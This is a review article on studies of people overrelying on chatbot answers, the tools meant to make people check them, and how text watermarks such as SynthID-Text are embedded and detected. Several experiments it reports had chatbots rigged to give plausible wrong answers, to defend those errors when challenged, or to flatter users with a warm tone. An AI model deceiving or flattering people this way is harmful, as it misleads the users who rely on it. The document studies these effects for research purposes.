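| With AI, payment | 8% | 16% | 76% |

Over six questions, the average paid participant would lose about 3 cents working alone (60 × (0.27 − 0.32)) and about 36 cents with AI (60 × (0.16 − 0.76)).

Even so, people with AI mostly chose sensibly given what they believed. In the experiment that measured confidence, paid participants with AI rated their confidence at 73.5 on average, and anyone who is 73.5% sure should answer under this rule. Their mistake was being so sure, which may be why payment did not get people to say "I don't know" again, although it did make them ask for advice less often (4.5 times out of six instead of 5.3).

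In the final experiment, the advice appeared without anyone asking for it, like the AI summary above a page of search results, and it evidently still misled people. Among unpaid participants, "I don't know" responses fell from 35% to 1% and accuracy fell from 27% to 7%.

People ought to answer more questions when they have a reliable assistant, so a fall in "I don't know" responses is not harmful in itself. Marcoccia and colleagues did not test an assistant that was usually right, so their results don't show whether people using one would still doubt the answers that deserve it.

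### Judging news after the chatbot is gone

People need some skill of their own to catch a chatbot's errors, and relying on the chatbot might weaken that skill. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) tested this at MIT with an assistant that was nearly always right. The researchers tested the assistant on 55 news items beforehand and dropped the six it misjudged. The study is therefore about whether people lose skill rather than whether they believe wrong answers.

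In three sessions over four weeks, 67 people judged whether headlines with pictures were real or made by AI. They discussed each item with a chatbot that tried to persuade them of the right answer, then judged new items without it. With the chatbot, their accuracy was about 21 percentage points higher than before the conversation. On the new items, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first, almost entirely because they missed more of the fakes.

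MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* describes this as a decline from "before the study started", but the paper compares judgments made just after using the chatbot in the first and last sessions. Accuracy at the start of each session, before people used the chatbot that day, fell by only 6.8 points, which could be due to chance.

The larger drop therefore fits tiredness or a short-lived dependence at least as well as a lasting loss of skill, and Rani and colleagues mention fatigue and some recovery between sessions. They also had no group that went through the same sessions without a chatbot, so they can't rule out that people were bored by the third round.

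An earlier experiment by the same group, reported in *Can dialogues with AI systems help humans better discern visual misinformation?* (2025), gives better evidence that people failed to learn. Its 80 participants went from about 60% accuracy to 90% with a chatbot's help, then back to 60% on new items without it. People may not notice that they haven't learned. According to MIT News, roughly a quarter of participants in the four-week study felt they were getting better at spotting fakes.

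### How much carries over to everyday use

The assistants in these experiments were wrong far more often than current models. Shaw and Nave's assistant was wrong half the time, and the one in the film experiments was almost always wrong. Google's AI Overviews were wrong 9% of the time in Oumi's test. When Marcoccia and colleagues asked three newer models their film questions in July 2026, all three failed on the hardest but were often right on the others.

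The stakes were also tiny, so people had little reason to look up the answer to a question about a turtle when a mistake lost them only 10 cents. The tasks were designed to have tempting wrong answers, which most everyday questions don't have. The fall in accuracy from 27% to 9% is therefore not a good estimate of how much chatbots reduce their users' accuracy in everyday use.

The experiments are more useful for estimating the share of wrong answers that people follow. The expected harm from hallucination depends partly on this share, which could be higher or lower outside the laboratory. People may check answers more when a mistake could endanger their health or job, and less when the assistant has been right many times in a row.

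Møller, Pierri and colleagues (2026), in *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, came closer to testing an assistant that users had some reason to trust. They had 917 people answer questions about YouTube videos in three rounds. One group's assistant was helpful for two rounds and then, without notice, gave plausible wrong answers in the third. Among people who had not watched the part of the video with the answer, accuracy fell to around 20%, about 30 percentage points below that of people who had not watched it either but had no AI. Average confidence stayed near 4.5 out of 5.

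Two rounds with a helpful assistant thus did not protect people from a deceptive one in the third. The experiment can't show whether those rounds made people more trusting, because no group had a deceptive assistant from the start.

### When it is rational to follow

Shaw and Nave call following an assistant without checking "cognitive surrender", but write that it is "not inherently irrational", since deferring to a statistically better system may be the best choice available.

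Suppose someone working alone is right 60% of the time. If they always follow an assistant that is right 90% of the time, they gain 30 percentage points. If the assistant is right 50% of the time, they lose 10. The next table adds two other kinds of user. One follows right advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time, the rates from Shaw and Nave's first experiment. The other can always tell right advice from wrong. When either user rejects the advice, they use their own answer, which is right 60% of the time whether or not the assistant is right.

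| Assistant is right | Works alone | Always follows | Follows at the measured rates | Follows only right advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time | 60% | 90% | 88.6% | 96% |
| 50% of the time | 60% | 50% | 54.6% | 80% |

With the better assistant, the user who sometimes rejects advice does slightly worse than the one who never does. Out of 100 answers, the first user rejects about seven that are right and two that are wrong. Vague suspicion is therefore not much of a safeguard against a good assistant's errors.

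The same reasoning changes how Shaw and Nave's own results look. Their chatbot was right about half the time, so the average accuracy of people who had it was about 51%, compared with 46% for those working alone. The puzzles were hard enough that even a chatbot no better than a coin toss helped slightly. If people's behaviour stayed the same, access would be worthwhile with any chatbot that was right more than about 36% of the time:

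71.0q + 31.5(1 − q) = 45.8, so q ≈ 0.36

Here q is the share of questions on which the chatbot is right. The same calculation gives about 53% for the group with payment and feedback, who reasoned better alone. When the chatbot was right half the time, that group scored 63.3%, about the same as the 64.2% they scored alone.

The argument's weak point is that users have to know roughly how good the assistant is on the question in front of them. Participants in the film experiments had no way to know that the assistant's accuracy on those questions was close to zero. A chatbot may be excellent on average but poor on small visual details, and its answers sound the same in both cases.

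### Which errors remain, and who could catch them

If reliance is rational on average, the concern becomes the errors that remain. Suppose a person is right 60% of the time, an assistant is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. Out of 100 questions, the person would get 40 wrong alone but only 10 wrong by always following the assistant. Following it would correct 36 of the person's errors, leave the 4 that both get wrong, and introduce 6 new ones.

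Only the 6 new errors count as overreliance if the standard is what the person would have achieved alone. If the person could correct those 6 by spending five minutes on each of the 100 answers, checking would take 500 minutes, or more than 80 minutes per error corrected.

Assuming independence can overestimate or underestimate how many errors the user could catch. If an assistant fails mostly on obscure facts, its user would probably have been wrong too, and could catch fewer than 6 errors. The user could catch more than 6 if the assistant fails on something the user has seen first-hand.

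In the video experiment, wrong answers from the AI lowered people's accuracy by 29 to 32 points if they had not watched the relevant part of the video, but by only 5 to 9 points if they had. Møller and colleagues did not decide who watched, so the watchers may have been more careful people to begin with. Still, someone who has not seen the evidence can't notice when an answer contradicts it, and can only judge whether the answer sounds plausible. In the round with wrong answers, people who had not watched gave 45% of the answers about short videos and 60% of those about longer ones.

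Expertise gives only partial protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. They could check each suggestion against the mammogram itself. The first ten suggestions were right, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

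### Doctors who receive wrong advice

People trained in AI can still be misled by its errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a randomised trial with 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o). Its suggestions were error-free for one group, while the researchers inserted clinically significant mistakes for the other. About 70% of doctors in both groups consulted ChatGPT, and those exposed to the flawed advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

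The trial's preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, describes its aim as comparing erroneous recommendations with error-free ones. The trial therefore can't show how much worse the doctors did with erroneous advice than they would have done alone, because good advice may have helped the other group and widened the gap. The mammogram figures have the same limitation.

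*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a study in which 223 health professionals did much better on simulated cases when they had correct AI support, but wrong recommendations lowered their accuracy significantly below baseline.

Patients have less knowledge to check a wrong answer against. DHInsights reports an MIT study in which people compared doctors' answers to medical questions with accurate and inaccurate AI answers. They found the AI answers more thorough and easier to understand, and preferred them even when they were wrong. Nobody had told them which answers came from AI, so the preference can't have come from trust in AI.

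### When good advice does not get through

People can also come to harm when they use a chatbot that can produce the right answer. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of everyday medical situations. Participants had to name the conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three language models, which the researchers had not set up to give wrong answers. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and trusted health websites.

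When the researchers gave the models the full descriptions, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, which was worse than the control group. The models alone chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time, while people using them did so less than 44.2% of the time, about as often as the control group.

In the transcripts of conversations with real users, the three models named a relevant condition about 69% of the time on average. So accuracy fell by about 26 percentage points before the model had given a useful answer, and by at least another 34 between that answer and what the user wrote down.

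The first loss came partly from users leaving out information that a doctor would have asked for. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 opened with only part of the necessary information, and in 7 of those the user added more later. The models also misread some messages. Two users described nearly the same symptoms of a bleed around the brain, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

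In the second loss, users failed to use a right suggestion they had been given, which looks like underreliance, but they also believed wrong ones. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and only 34% were right. Of the conditions that users finally listed, 38.7% were right, which is hardly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

Bean and colleagues collected these conversations between August and October 2024, and much better models have since replaced all three, so the scores of the models alone are out of date. Only a new study with real users could settle whether today's models are also better at drawing out missing symptoms and making the right suggestion stand out. When the researchers replaced the participants with language models simulating patients, the simulated patients did better than the people, and their results predicted little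 about how real users would do.

Doctors also leave good advice unused. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked through up to six cases. Doctors who had a language model had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those without one, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors who worked without it. These doctors lost more by ignoring the model than by believing it, so more suspicion of AI would have been the wrong remedy for them.

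## Tests of ways to make people check AI answers

Payment and instant feedback helped people reject a chatbot's wrong answers in Shaw and Nave's puzzles, but few users get either outside an experiment. Developers can more easily change the answer, such as by adding sources, marking doubtful passages or showing a warning. A fair test of these changes has to include both right and wrong answers, because people who become more suspicious of a chatbot may also start rejecting its right answers.

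### The cost of general suspicion

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, measured both effects in an online experiment with 400 people. Participants answered two hard logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, then saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o and answered again. The advice was right or wrong at random. For one group, red or pink shading marked words the model had given a low probability while writing. The table shows what people did with advice that differed from their first answer, with and without shading.

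| Advice | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 66% → 52% (appropriate reliance) | 34% → 48% (underreliance) |
| Wrong | 56% → 38% (overreliance) | 44% → 62% (appropriate reliance) |

Shading reduced acceptance of wrong advice by 18 percentage points. Acceptance of right advice also fell by 14 points, although that could be due to chance. The gap between the two acceptance rates, a rough measure of how well people tell right advice from wrong, grew only from 10 points to 14.

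Whether shading does more good than harm depends on how often the assistant is right. Suppose 100 pieces of advice conflict with what a user thought, and half of them are right. At these rates, shading would stop the user from accepting 9 wrong pieces and 7 right ones. If 90 of the 100 are right, it would stop the user from accepting about 2 wrong pieces and 13 right ones. In that case, shading is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer does at least about seven times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

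People who reject wrong advice may still answer incorrectly. Participants had answered only 36% of the LSAT questions correctly on their own, so many of those who rejected wrong advice kept a different wrong answer.

### Explanations and sources

Chatbots usually explain their answers, and many now add links. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested both features with 308 people. Each person answered eight difficult yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. They saw prepared answers from an imaginary assistant called Theta, which was right half the time. Theta's answers came with an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither. The last column shows the average share of questions people answered correctly, calculated from the other two columns.

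| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

People shown an answer with no explanation or sources accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. The researchers had picked questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so the false answers sounded more plausible. Explanations made people accept both right and wrong answers more often, by amounts that did not differ significantly. Sources made people accept right answers more often and wrong answers less often, so they helped people tell the two apart.

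Sources alone were best at preventing overreliance, but they would not be the best choice for an accurate assistant. If Theta had been right 90% of the time and people had behaved the same way, they would have answered 74% of questions correctly with both sources and an explanation, and 69% with sources alone. An explanation leads people to accept more answers, both right and wrong, and with an accurate assistant the extra right answers outnumber the extra wrong ones.

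Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source, and 45 clicked on at least one every time they had the chance. When the AI's answer was wrong, people who clicked were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't click. This difference may be partly because more careful people click, and even after clicking, people accepted 63% of wrong answers. People spent about two minutes on a question when they clicked and about one minute when they didn't.

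Some participants treated links as a sign of quality. Twenty-nine wrote that they had rejected answers because they had no sources, although in this experiment right and wrong answers had sources equally often. When the answer was wrong, sources also raised participants' average confidence from 4.9 to 5.4 out of 7.

The sources in this experiment were real, relevant and mostly accurate, even when Theta's answer was wrong. A reader who opened one could often find the correct fact. But in the audits of AI search, many cited pages did not state the claim they were cited for. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues warn that poor sources might even increase overreliance by making a wrong answer look better supported than it is.

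People also accepted wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself (69.7%) than when it was consistent (83.3%). In the Brazil question, for example, the wrong answer was "yes", but the explanation put Brazil's population at 213 million out of 430 million, which is about half. Only three of the questions had such contradictions, and the researchers had not planted them, so those questions may have been easier. Software could look for contradictions and highlight them, but the researchers did not test this.

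### Marking the doubtful parts

Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, first measured what people lose when they switch from ordinary search to AI search. They asked 90 people to choose between pairs of SUVs for a delivery business by comparing cargo space with length. One group used an ordinary search engine and the other used a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5.

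People with the AI tool took 1.6 minutes per choice on average, while people with ordinary search took 3.4 minutes. The two groups did about equally well on the first four choices. The fifth involved a car for which the model tended to give the cargo space with the seats up instead of down. On that choice, 93% of people with ordinary search were right, compared with only 47% of those with the AI tool. The two groups still rated their results as equally reliable.

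Of the 30 people with the AI tool who made a single query for the last choice, 23 got a wrong answer and accepted it. All 11 who made four or more queries got accurate information and chose correctly. Breaking a question into parts may help, though these people chose for themselves how to search.

The second experiment, with 120 people, added colour to the AI tool's figures. Numbers to which the model had given a probability of 50% or less appeared in red, and one group also saw the rest in green. On the difficult choice, accuracy was 26% without colour, 53% with red alone and 58% with both colours. Most of the improvement came from people who saw red and asked again. Among people who saw coloured figures and began with a complex comparison, 5 of 24 made a useful follow-up query on an easy choice, compared with 15 of 31 on the difficult one, where there were errors to find.

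This was close to an ideal test of marking. The researchers had given the model the correct measurements for everything except the first query of the last choice, so its errors tended to appear in red, and a second query could correct them. A model's word probabilities are usually a less reliable guide to errors, because they measure how predictable a word is. A model can give a high probability to a wrong number, or split the probability between two good synonyms.

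The benefit largely disappears when the marks match errors less closely. In Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, 192 people answered eight hard medical questions with prepared answers from GPT-4o mini, four of which were wrong. The researchers displayed the model's uncertainty in three ways and did not select answers for which the display was accurate.

| Uncertainty shown for | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
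|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83% | 52% |
| The whole answer | 77% | 55% |
| Each step of the reasoning | 82% | 52% |
| Each word | 89% | 57% |

None of the displays improved accuracy. Marking each word raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers by about six points, so people trusted the answers more but were no better at telling them apart. Shading had lowered acceptance in the LSAT experiment. The difference may arise because a mostly unshaded answer looks reassuring, but neither experiment tested this.

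Marking each step of the reasoning left acceptance unchanged but reduced checking. Participants clicked about 0.32 links per question, compared with 0.56 without marks, and ran fewer web searches. They seem to have relied on the uncertainty scores instead of looking things up, which is risky because models often express high confidence in wrong answers.

### Words of doubt and general disclaimers

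A model can also express doubt in words. Villavicencio and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Sunnie Kim and others in which the phrase "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers, while an impersonal mention of uncertainty worked less well. *The Decision to Verify* reports that in the same experiment, which also used medical questions, looking things up on the web improved people's accuracy, but people with the AI were still less accurate overall than those without it.

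Like coloured marks, such phrases help only if they appear in the right places. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) cites experiments in which reliable expressions of uncertainty improved accuracy on tasks. But *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) cites earlier research in which English-language models were less accurate when they used words of certainty. Readers who relied on those models' tone would have put more trust in the less accurate answers.

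A disclaimer is simpler because it appears under every answer, right or wrong. In the LSAT experiment, a reminder to verify the information reduced acceptance of wrong advice from 56% to 44% without reducing acceptance of right advice, which rose slightly from 66% to 71%. It was the only remedy there that significantly improved the balance between the two, and it added little reading time.

The disclaimer's effect on the LSAT task could easily be due to chance. Bo and colleagues made twelve comparisons of this kind across two tasks, and only this one was statistically significant. On the other task, in which the same people estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in a jar, the disclaimer did not significantly improve the balance.

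In a survey of 52 people, *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) found that some took an AI disclaimer as a sign of honesty. The survey did not compare right and wrong answers.

Bo and colleagues also tried giving the reasoning without the final answer, so that people had to work it out. On the jar task, people ignored bad advice 43% of the time, up from 15%, but moved towards good advice only 67% of the time, down from 91%. The time they spent on the advice, relative to their first attempt, nearly doubled. Some people may have decided that the calculation wasn't worth doing. This method might suit a teacher who wants students to think, but it would be a poor default for a search assistant.

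### Who checks when search is one click away

Most of these experiments gave people a fixed answer and few other tools. *The Decision to Verify* came closer to ordinary use. Its 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions on a page with a chatbot and a web search button, and they could open any other site. The chatbot was right on three randomly chosen questions and wrong on the other three. A browser extension recorded which sites people visited.

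Checking was mostly a personal habit. Eighty-two people opened ordinary websites for all six questions, and 63 opened none for any of them. The accuracy of the chatbot's answers had no detectable effect on whether people checked. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to look elsewhere, while those who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot were more likely to open an ordinary website. Only about 1% of the ordinary pages people visited came from the chatbot's own links.

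Visiting a larger number of ordinary websites was not associated with higher accuracy. This is partly because the researchers chose questions on which web sources conflict. One asked which animals, apart from primates, were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. The answer is bottlenose dolphins, but a later study of elephants became more famous, and many sites name elephants instead. Searching would probably help more with typical questions, but the paper cites five experiments in which searching online made people more likely to believe false news.

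People who consulted more AI sources were more accurate, and the paper suggests checking answers with a second AI tool. Its data only weakly support this, because people were no more accurate on the questions for which they consulted more AI sources than they usually did. People who consult several tools may therefore be more accurate for other reasons. A second chatbot may also repeat the first one's mistake.

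General suspicion again both helped and hurt. People who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot were better at rejecting wrong answers but worse at accepting right ones. People more familiar with AI terms and tools were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong, and not significantly less accurate when it was right. They didn't check more often, so they may have been better at judging what they found. This is only a correlation, but it is a reason to test whether teaching people about chatbots helps.

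The researchers also varied the chatbot's tone, showing some people neutral answers and others the same answers rewritten with emojis, emotional words and the opening "Amazing question!" The warm tone roughly doubled the odds that people would accept a wrong answer. The estimated effect on right answers was almost as large but narrowly missed significance. The researchers found it particularly concerning that only the effect on wrong answers was significant, but warmth probably raises trust in all answers, and a neutral tone would then lower trust in right answers too. Tone did not significantly affect accuracy or how often people checked.

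### Warning signs in how people work

If checking is a habit, software might identify the people who need a reminder and remind only them. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, looked for signs of overreliance in mouse and keyboard activity. Their 77 participants used a chatbot to rank survival equipment, summarise a scientific article and plan a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to make plausible errors and to defend them if challenged. Software grouped similar stretches of activity, and the researchers compared how much the errors had affected people's work in each group.

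Five patterns went with higher or lower overreliance:

- On the trip, people who relied heavily on the chatbot copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. Those who relied on it less did so one to three times and sometimes edited the text.
- A period of careful reading at the start of the task appeared in groups with low overreliance and never in those with high overreliance.
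- When ranking equipment, heavy users went back to the chatbot for each item. Others read its answer and then completed the ranking on their own.
- When summarising, heavy users scrolled quickly to a prominent place and moved large blocks of text. Others corrected particular words and phrases.
- Some heavy users hesitated and questioned the chatbot, but accepted its answer in the end. One wrote that it "convinced me".

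Copying is a less informative sign of overreliance because it overlaps with the measure itself, since someone who pastes a whole summary also pastes any errors in it. Reading the task first is more informative because it happens before the chatbot can mislead anyone. Even so, the experiment can't show that making people read first would help. The 15-minute limit on each task may also have encouraged shortcuts.

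Liu, Zhou and colleagues suggest a response to each pattern, such as highlighting names and numbers when someone pastes text repeatedly, but they have not tested any of these. A targeted reminder could avoid some of the drawbacks of making people suspicious of every answer, but it would still interrupt people who copy quickly because they already know the answer is right.

### Evidence from outside short online studies

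The LSAT and jar experiment took people about 10 minutes, the one on sources 15, and the one on medical questions 24. The clearest improvements in telling correct answers from incorrect ones came from accurate sources and from marks that coincided with errors, and both were found in single online sessions. On disclaimers, Bo and colleagues cite a classroom study in which a warning reduced students' reliance on incorrect guidance, but they don't say whether the students also rejected more correct guidance.

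The setting can change behaviour considerably. Before their main experiment, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues had 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT. The rate of clicking on sources was 64% in those sessions, compared with 26% in the online experiment. The LSAT experiment also made everyone answer before seeing any advice, a step that already encourages people to think for themselves and that many chatbot users skip.

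Repetition is a particular problem for disclaimers because people learn to ignore warnings that are usually unnecessary. Participants in the LSAT and jar experiment saw the disclaimer four times, but someone who asks a chatbot ten questions a day would see it more than 3,600 times a year.

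## SynthID-Text and what a text watermark can prove

Warnings and links help only readers who pay attention to them. A text watermark doesn't depend on the reader's attention, because it is a pattern in the choice of words that people can't see but software can test for. It helps only with origin attribution. A watermark in one of Feldman's court filings would have been evidence that a chatbot had helped to write it, but someone would still have had to look up the cases to find out whether they were real.

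### How a key leaves a pattern in the words

A language model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability, and software then picks a token at random according to those probabilities. A watermark changes how the software picks. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer et al., 2023) described an influential early method. Before each pick, the software uses a secret key and the preceding text to divide the vocabulary into a new green list and red list, which look random to anyone without the key.

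*Authorship and the Politics and Ethics of LLM Watermarks* (2024) describes a strict and a soft version of the method. In the strict version, the software may pick only green words, which causes trouble when the one right word is red. The soft version raises the scores of green words, so the software usually picks a green word when several words would do, but it can still pick a red word that is far more likely than the alternatives.

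The detector doesn't need the model. It uses the key to rebuild the list for each position, then counts the green words. For a text of m tokens, with a fraction γ of the vocabulary on the green list, *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) gives the test statistic as:

z = (number of green tokens − γm) / √(mγ(1 − γ))

Suppose a text has 200 words, each a single token, and half the vocabulary is green at every step. Without a watermark, about 100 of the words should be green, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7. If the detector counts 130, then z = 30/√50 ≈ 4.2. About 1 in 75,000 unmarked texts would have a count at least that high, if each word has an independent and even chance of being green.

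The detector reports a watermark when z is above a threshold. A threshold of 2.33 gives a false positive rate of about 1%, and a 200-word text reaches it with 117 green words. A shorter text may miss the threshold even if the pattern is just as strong. With 26 green words out of 40, the share is again 65%, but z is only 6/√10 ≈ 1.9.

Favouring green words changes the model's probabilities, which can make the text worse. A second family of watermarks, first proposed by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson in 2022, leaves the probabilities alone and replaces the source of randomness. *Keyrings and TextOrca*, which the French AI company Mistral published in December 2026, explains the idea with coin tosses. A program can use a secret number to generate heads and tails that look just like real tosses. Anyone who knows the number can regenerate the sequence and compare it with the tosses. A real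 coin would match 12 tosses in a row only once in 4,096 attempts, so a match is good evidence that the tosses came from the program.

### Tournament sampling

SynthID-Text, from Google DeepMind, belongs to the second family in its usual configuration. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, describe how it picks each word through a knockout tournament:

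1. The software combines the secret key with the last four tokens to produce a seed, a number that fixes the "random" choices that follow.
2. From the seed, it gives every word in the vocabulary a score of 0 or 1 for each round of the tournament, as if by tossing a coin.
3. It draws candidates according to the model's own probabilities, eight of them for a three-round tournament, and pairs them at random. A likely word may appear several times.
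4. In each pair, the word with the higher score for that round goes through, and a coin toss settles ties. The winner of the last round becomes the next word.

A made-up example with one round shows how this can leave a trace without changing the model's probabilities overall. Suppose that after "The weather today was cold and", the model gives "grey" a probability of 70% and "overcast" 30%. The software draws two candidates.

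| Scores from the key | How often this happens | Chance that "grey" wins |
|---|---|---|
| The same for both words | 50% | 70% |
| "grey" 1, "overcast" 0 | 25% | 91% |
| "grey" 0, "overcast" 1 | 25% | 49% |

In the second row, "overcast" wins only if both candidates are "overcast", which has a probability of 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. In the third, "grey" wins only if both are "grey", which has a probability of 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%. The average probability of "grey" over all the rows is exactly 70%. The key therefore biases the choice in a particular sentence, but the biases cancel out across many sentences. Dathathri and colleagues prove that this holds for any set of probabilities when two candidates compete in each match.

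To detect the watermark, the software uses the key to recompute each word's score, then averages the scores. Unmarked text should average about 0.5. In the example, the two candidates differ 42% of the time, and when they differ, the winner scores 0.75 on average. The expected score is therefore 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.42 ≈ 0.61. If the model were 99% sure of one word, the candidates would differ only about 2% of the time, and the expected score would be 0.505, almost indistinguishable from unmarked text.

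More rounds add more evidence per word, though each adds less than the one before. The researchers generally used 30. Drawing every candidate for a 30-round tournament would take over a billion draws per word, but a faster implementation avoids this. The watermark slowed one of Google's small models by 0.57%.

Google then tested the watermark on Gemini users. It sent a random share of queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to an unwatermarked one, and compared about 20 million responses. The thumbs-up rates differed by 0.01% and the thumbs-down rates by 0.02%, and both differences could be due to chance. In a smaller test, people compared marked and unmarked answers to 3,000 questions side by side and had no significant preference on any of five aspects of quality.

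The live test is strong evidence that users don't notice the watermark. It didn't test detection, so the 20 million responses provide no information about false positives. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are also a crude measure, since a user may like an answer that contains a subtle error.

Outsiders can't repeat the comparison on a commercial chatbot, because no company has released matched outputs with the watermark on and off. *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) instead added SynthID-Text to two open models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. Perplexity, a measure of how predictable the text is, fell by 0.3% on each. Rerunning the unwatermarked Llama model with different random numbers changed it more, by 1.5%. But correctness fell by a few points on one of the models when the watermark was added.

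### Who marks text now, and who can check

Three of the largest AI companies now watermark at least some of their text. Google was the first of them, and the other two began in 2026, mainly to comply with European law.

| Company | Watermark | Text it covers | Who can test text for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | SynthID-Text | Gemini | No public service; the public portal covers images, video and audio |
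| Anthropic | A version of SynthID-Text | Supported Claude models, worldwide | Eligible organisations, in a private preview |
| OpenAI | textGrain | ChatGPT and Codex for eligible users in the EU; optional for developers elsewhere | Approved researchers and expert organisations |

Anthropic announced its watermark in August 2026, in *How Claude's text watermark works*. The list in Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* has since grown to 19 models, including several that predate the law's deadline. Organisations that can apply to use the detector include regulators, the police, news media, fact-checkers and schools.

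The Decoder's *OpenAI has a highly accurate ChatGPT text detector but won't release it* (2024) reports that OpenAI had a working text watermark by 2024 but didn't release it. Its current watermark, textGrain, combines ideas from both families. According to *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026), textGrain explicitly limits how much of the model's freedom of choice the watermark may use up, which reduces repetitive text but makes detection harder. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking and detection as "early technologies with significant limitations".

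Most readers therefore can't test a passage themselves, as Stellman (2026) points out in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*. Google opened its SynthID Detector website to everyone in October, but *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* (Simons, 2026) lists only pictures, video and audio as accepted files. Google has also published free detection software for SynthID-Text, which developers can use for text from their own models, but it can't detect the watermark in Gemini's text without Gemini's key.

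### How much the detectors find

The latest figures come mostly from the companies that designed the watermarks. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports OpenAI's results for texts about psychology. Mistral published figures for its own watermark, Keyrings, on 2 December. The independent figures come from *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* by Dao, Wu and colleagues (2026), who had to rebuild textGrain from its technical report because OpenAI's detector isn't public.

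| Watermark | Tester | Length in tokens | Intended false positive rate | Marked texts found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| textGrain | OpenAI | 200 | 1% | about 80% |
| textGrain | OpenAI | 400 | 1% | about 95% |
| Keyrings | Mistral | 256 | 0.1% | 91–95% |
| SynthID-Text, average score | Dao and colleagues | 1,000 | 1% | 97.8% |
| textGrain, rebuilt | Dao and colleagues | 1,000 | 1% | 99.9% |

The testers used different models and subjects, so the rows can't be used to rank the watermarks. Detection clearly improves with length, since OpenAI missed a fifth of texts at 200 tokens (roughly 150 words) and a twentieth at 400.

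Mistral detected more marked texts than OpenAI did at a similar length, with a false positive target ten times stricter. It also compared the methods directly and reports that Keyrings did better than three other watermarks, SynthID-Text, textGrain and TextSeal, when all four reduced the variety of a model's answers by a similar amount. OpenAI stated that textGrain equalled or beat the other methods it tested, including SynthID-Text, but published no figures for that comparison.

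### What a controlled false positive rate means

The main advantage of a watermark is that its designers know how detection scores should behave in text written without the key, so they can set a threshold that unmarked text will rarely exceed. If their assumptions hold, a detector with a target false positive rate of 1% will flag no more than 1% of unmarked texts. Dao and colleagues tested this with 1,000 keys per watermark on 12 collections of text and found that the false positive rate often exceeded the target.

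The promised false positive rate may hold only on average over all possible keys, while a company uses one key for everything. If 90% of keys never flag human writing and the other 10% flag a tenth of it, the average false positive rate is 1%, but a company with one of the worse keys has a rate of 10%.

Dao and colleagues call a key bad if its actual false-positive rate is above 1.5% when the target is 1%. For the Kirchenbauer method, 14.7% of keys were bad on the worst collection of text, although the average false-positive rate over all keys stayed below 1%. For the rebuilt textGrain, 4.5% of keys were bad. Bad keys arise because human writing is full of stock phrases. If a key puts many common word pairs on the green list, ordinary prose will look watermarked.

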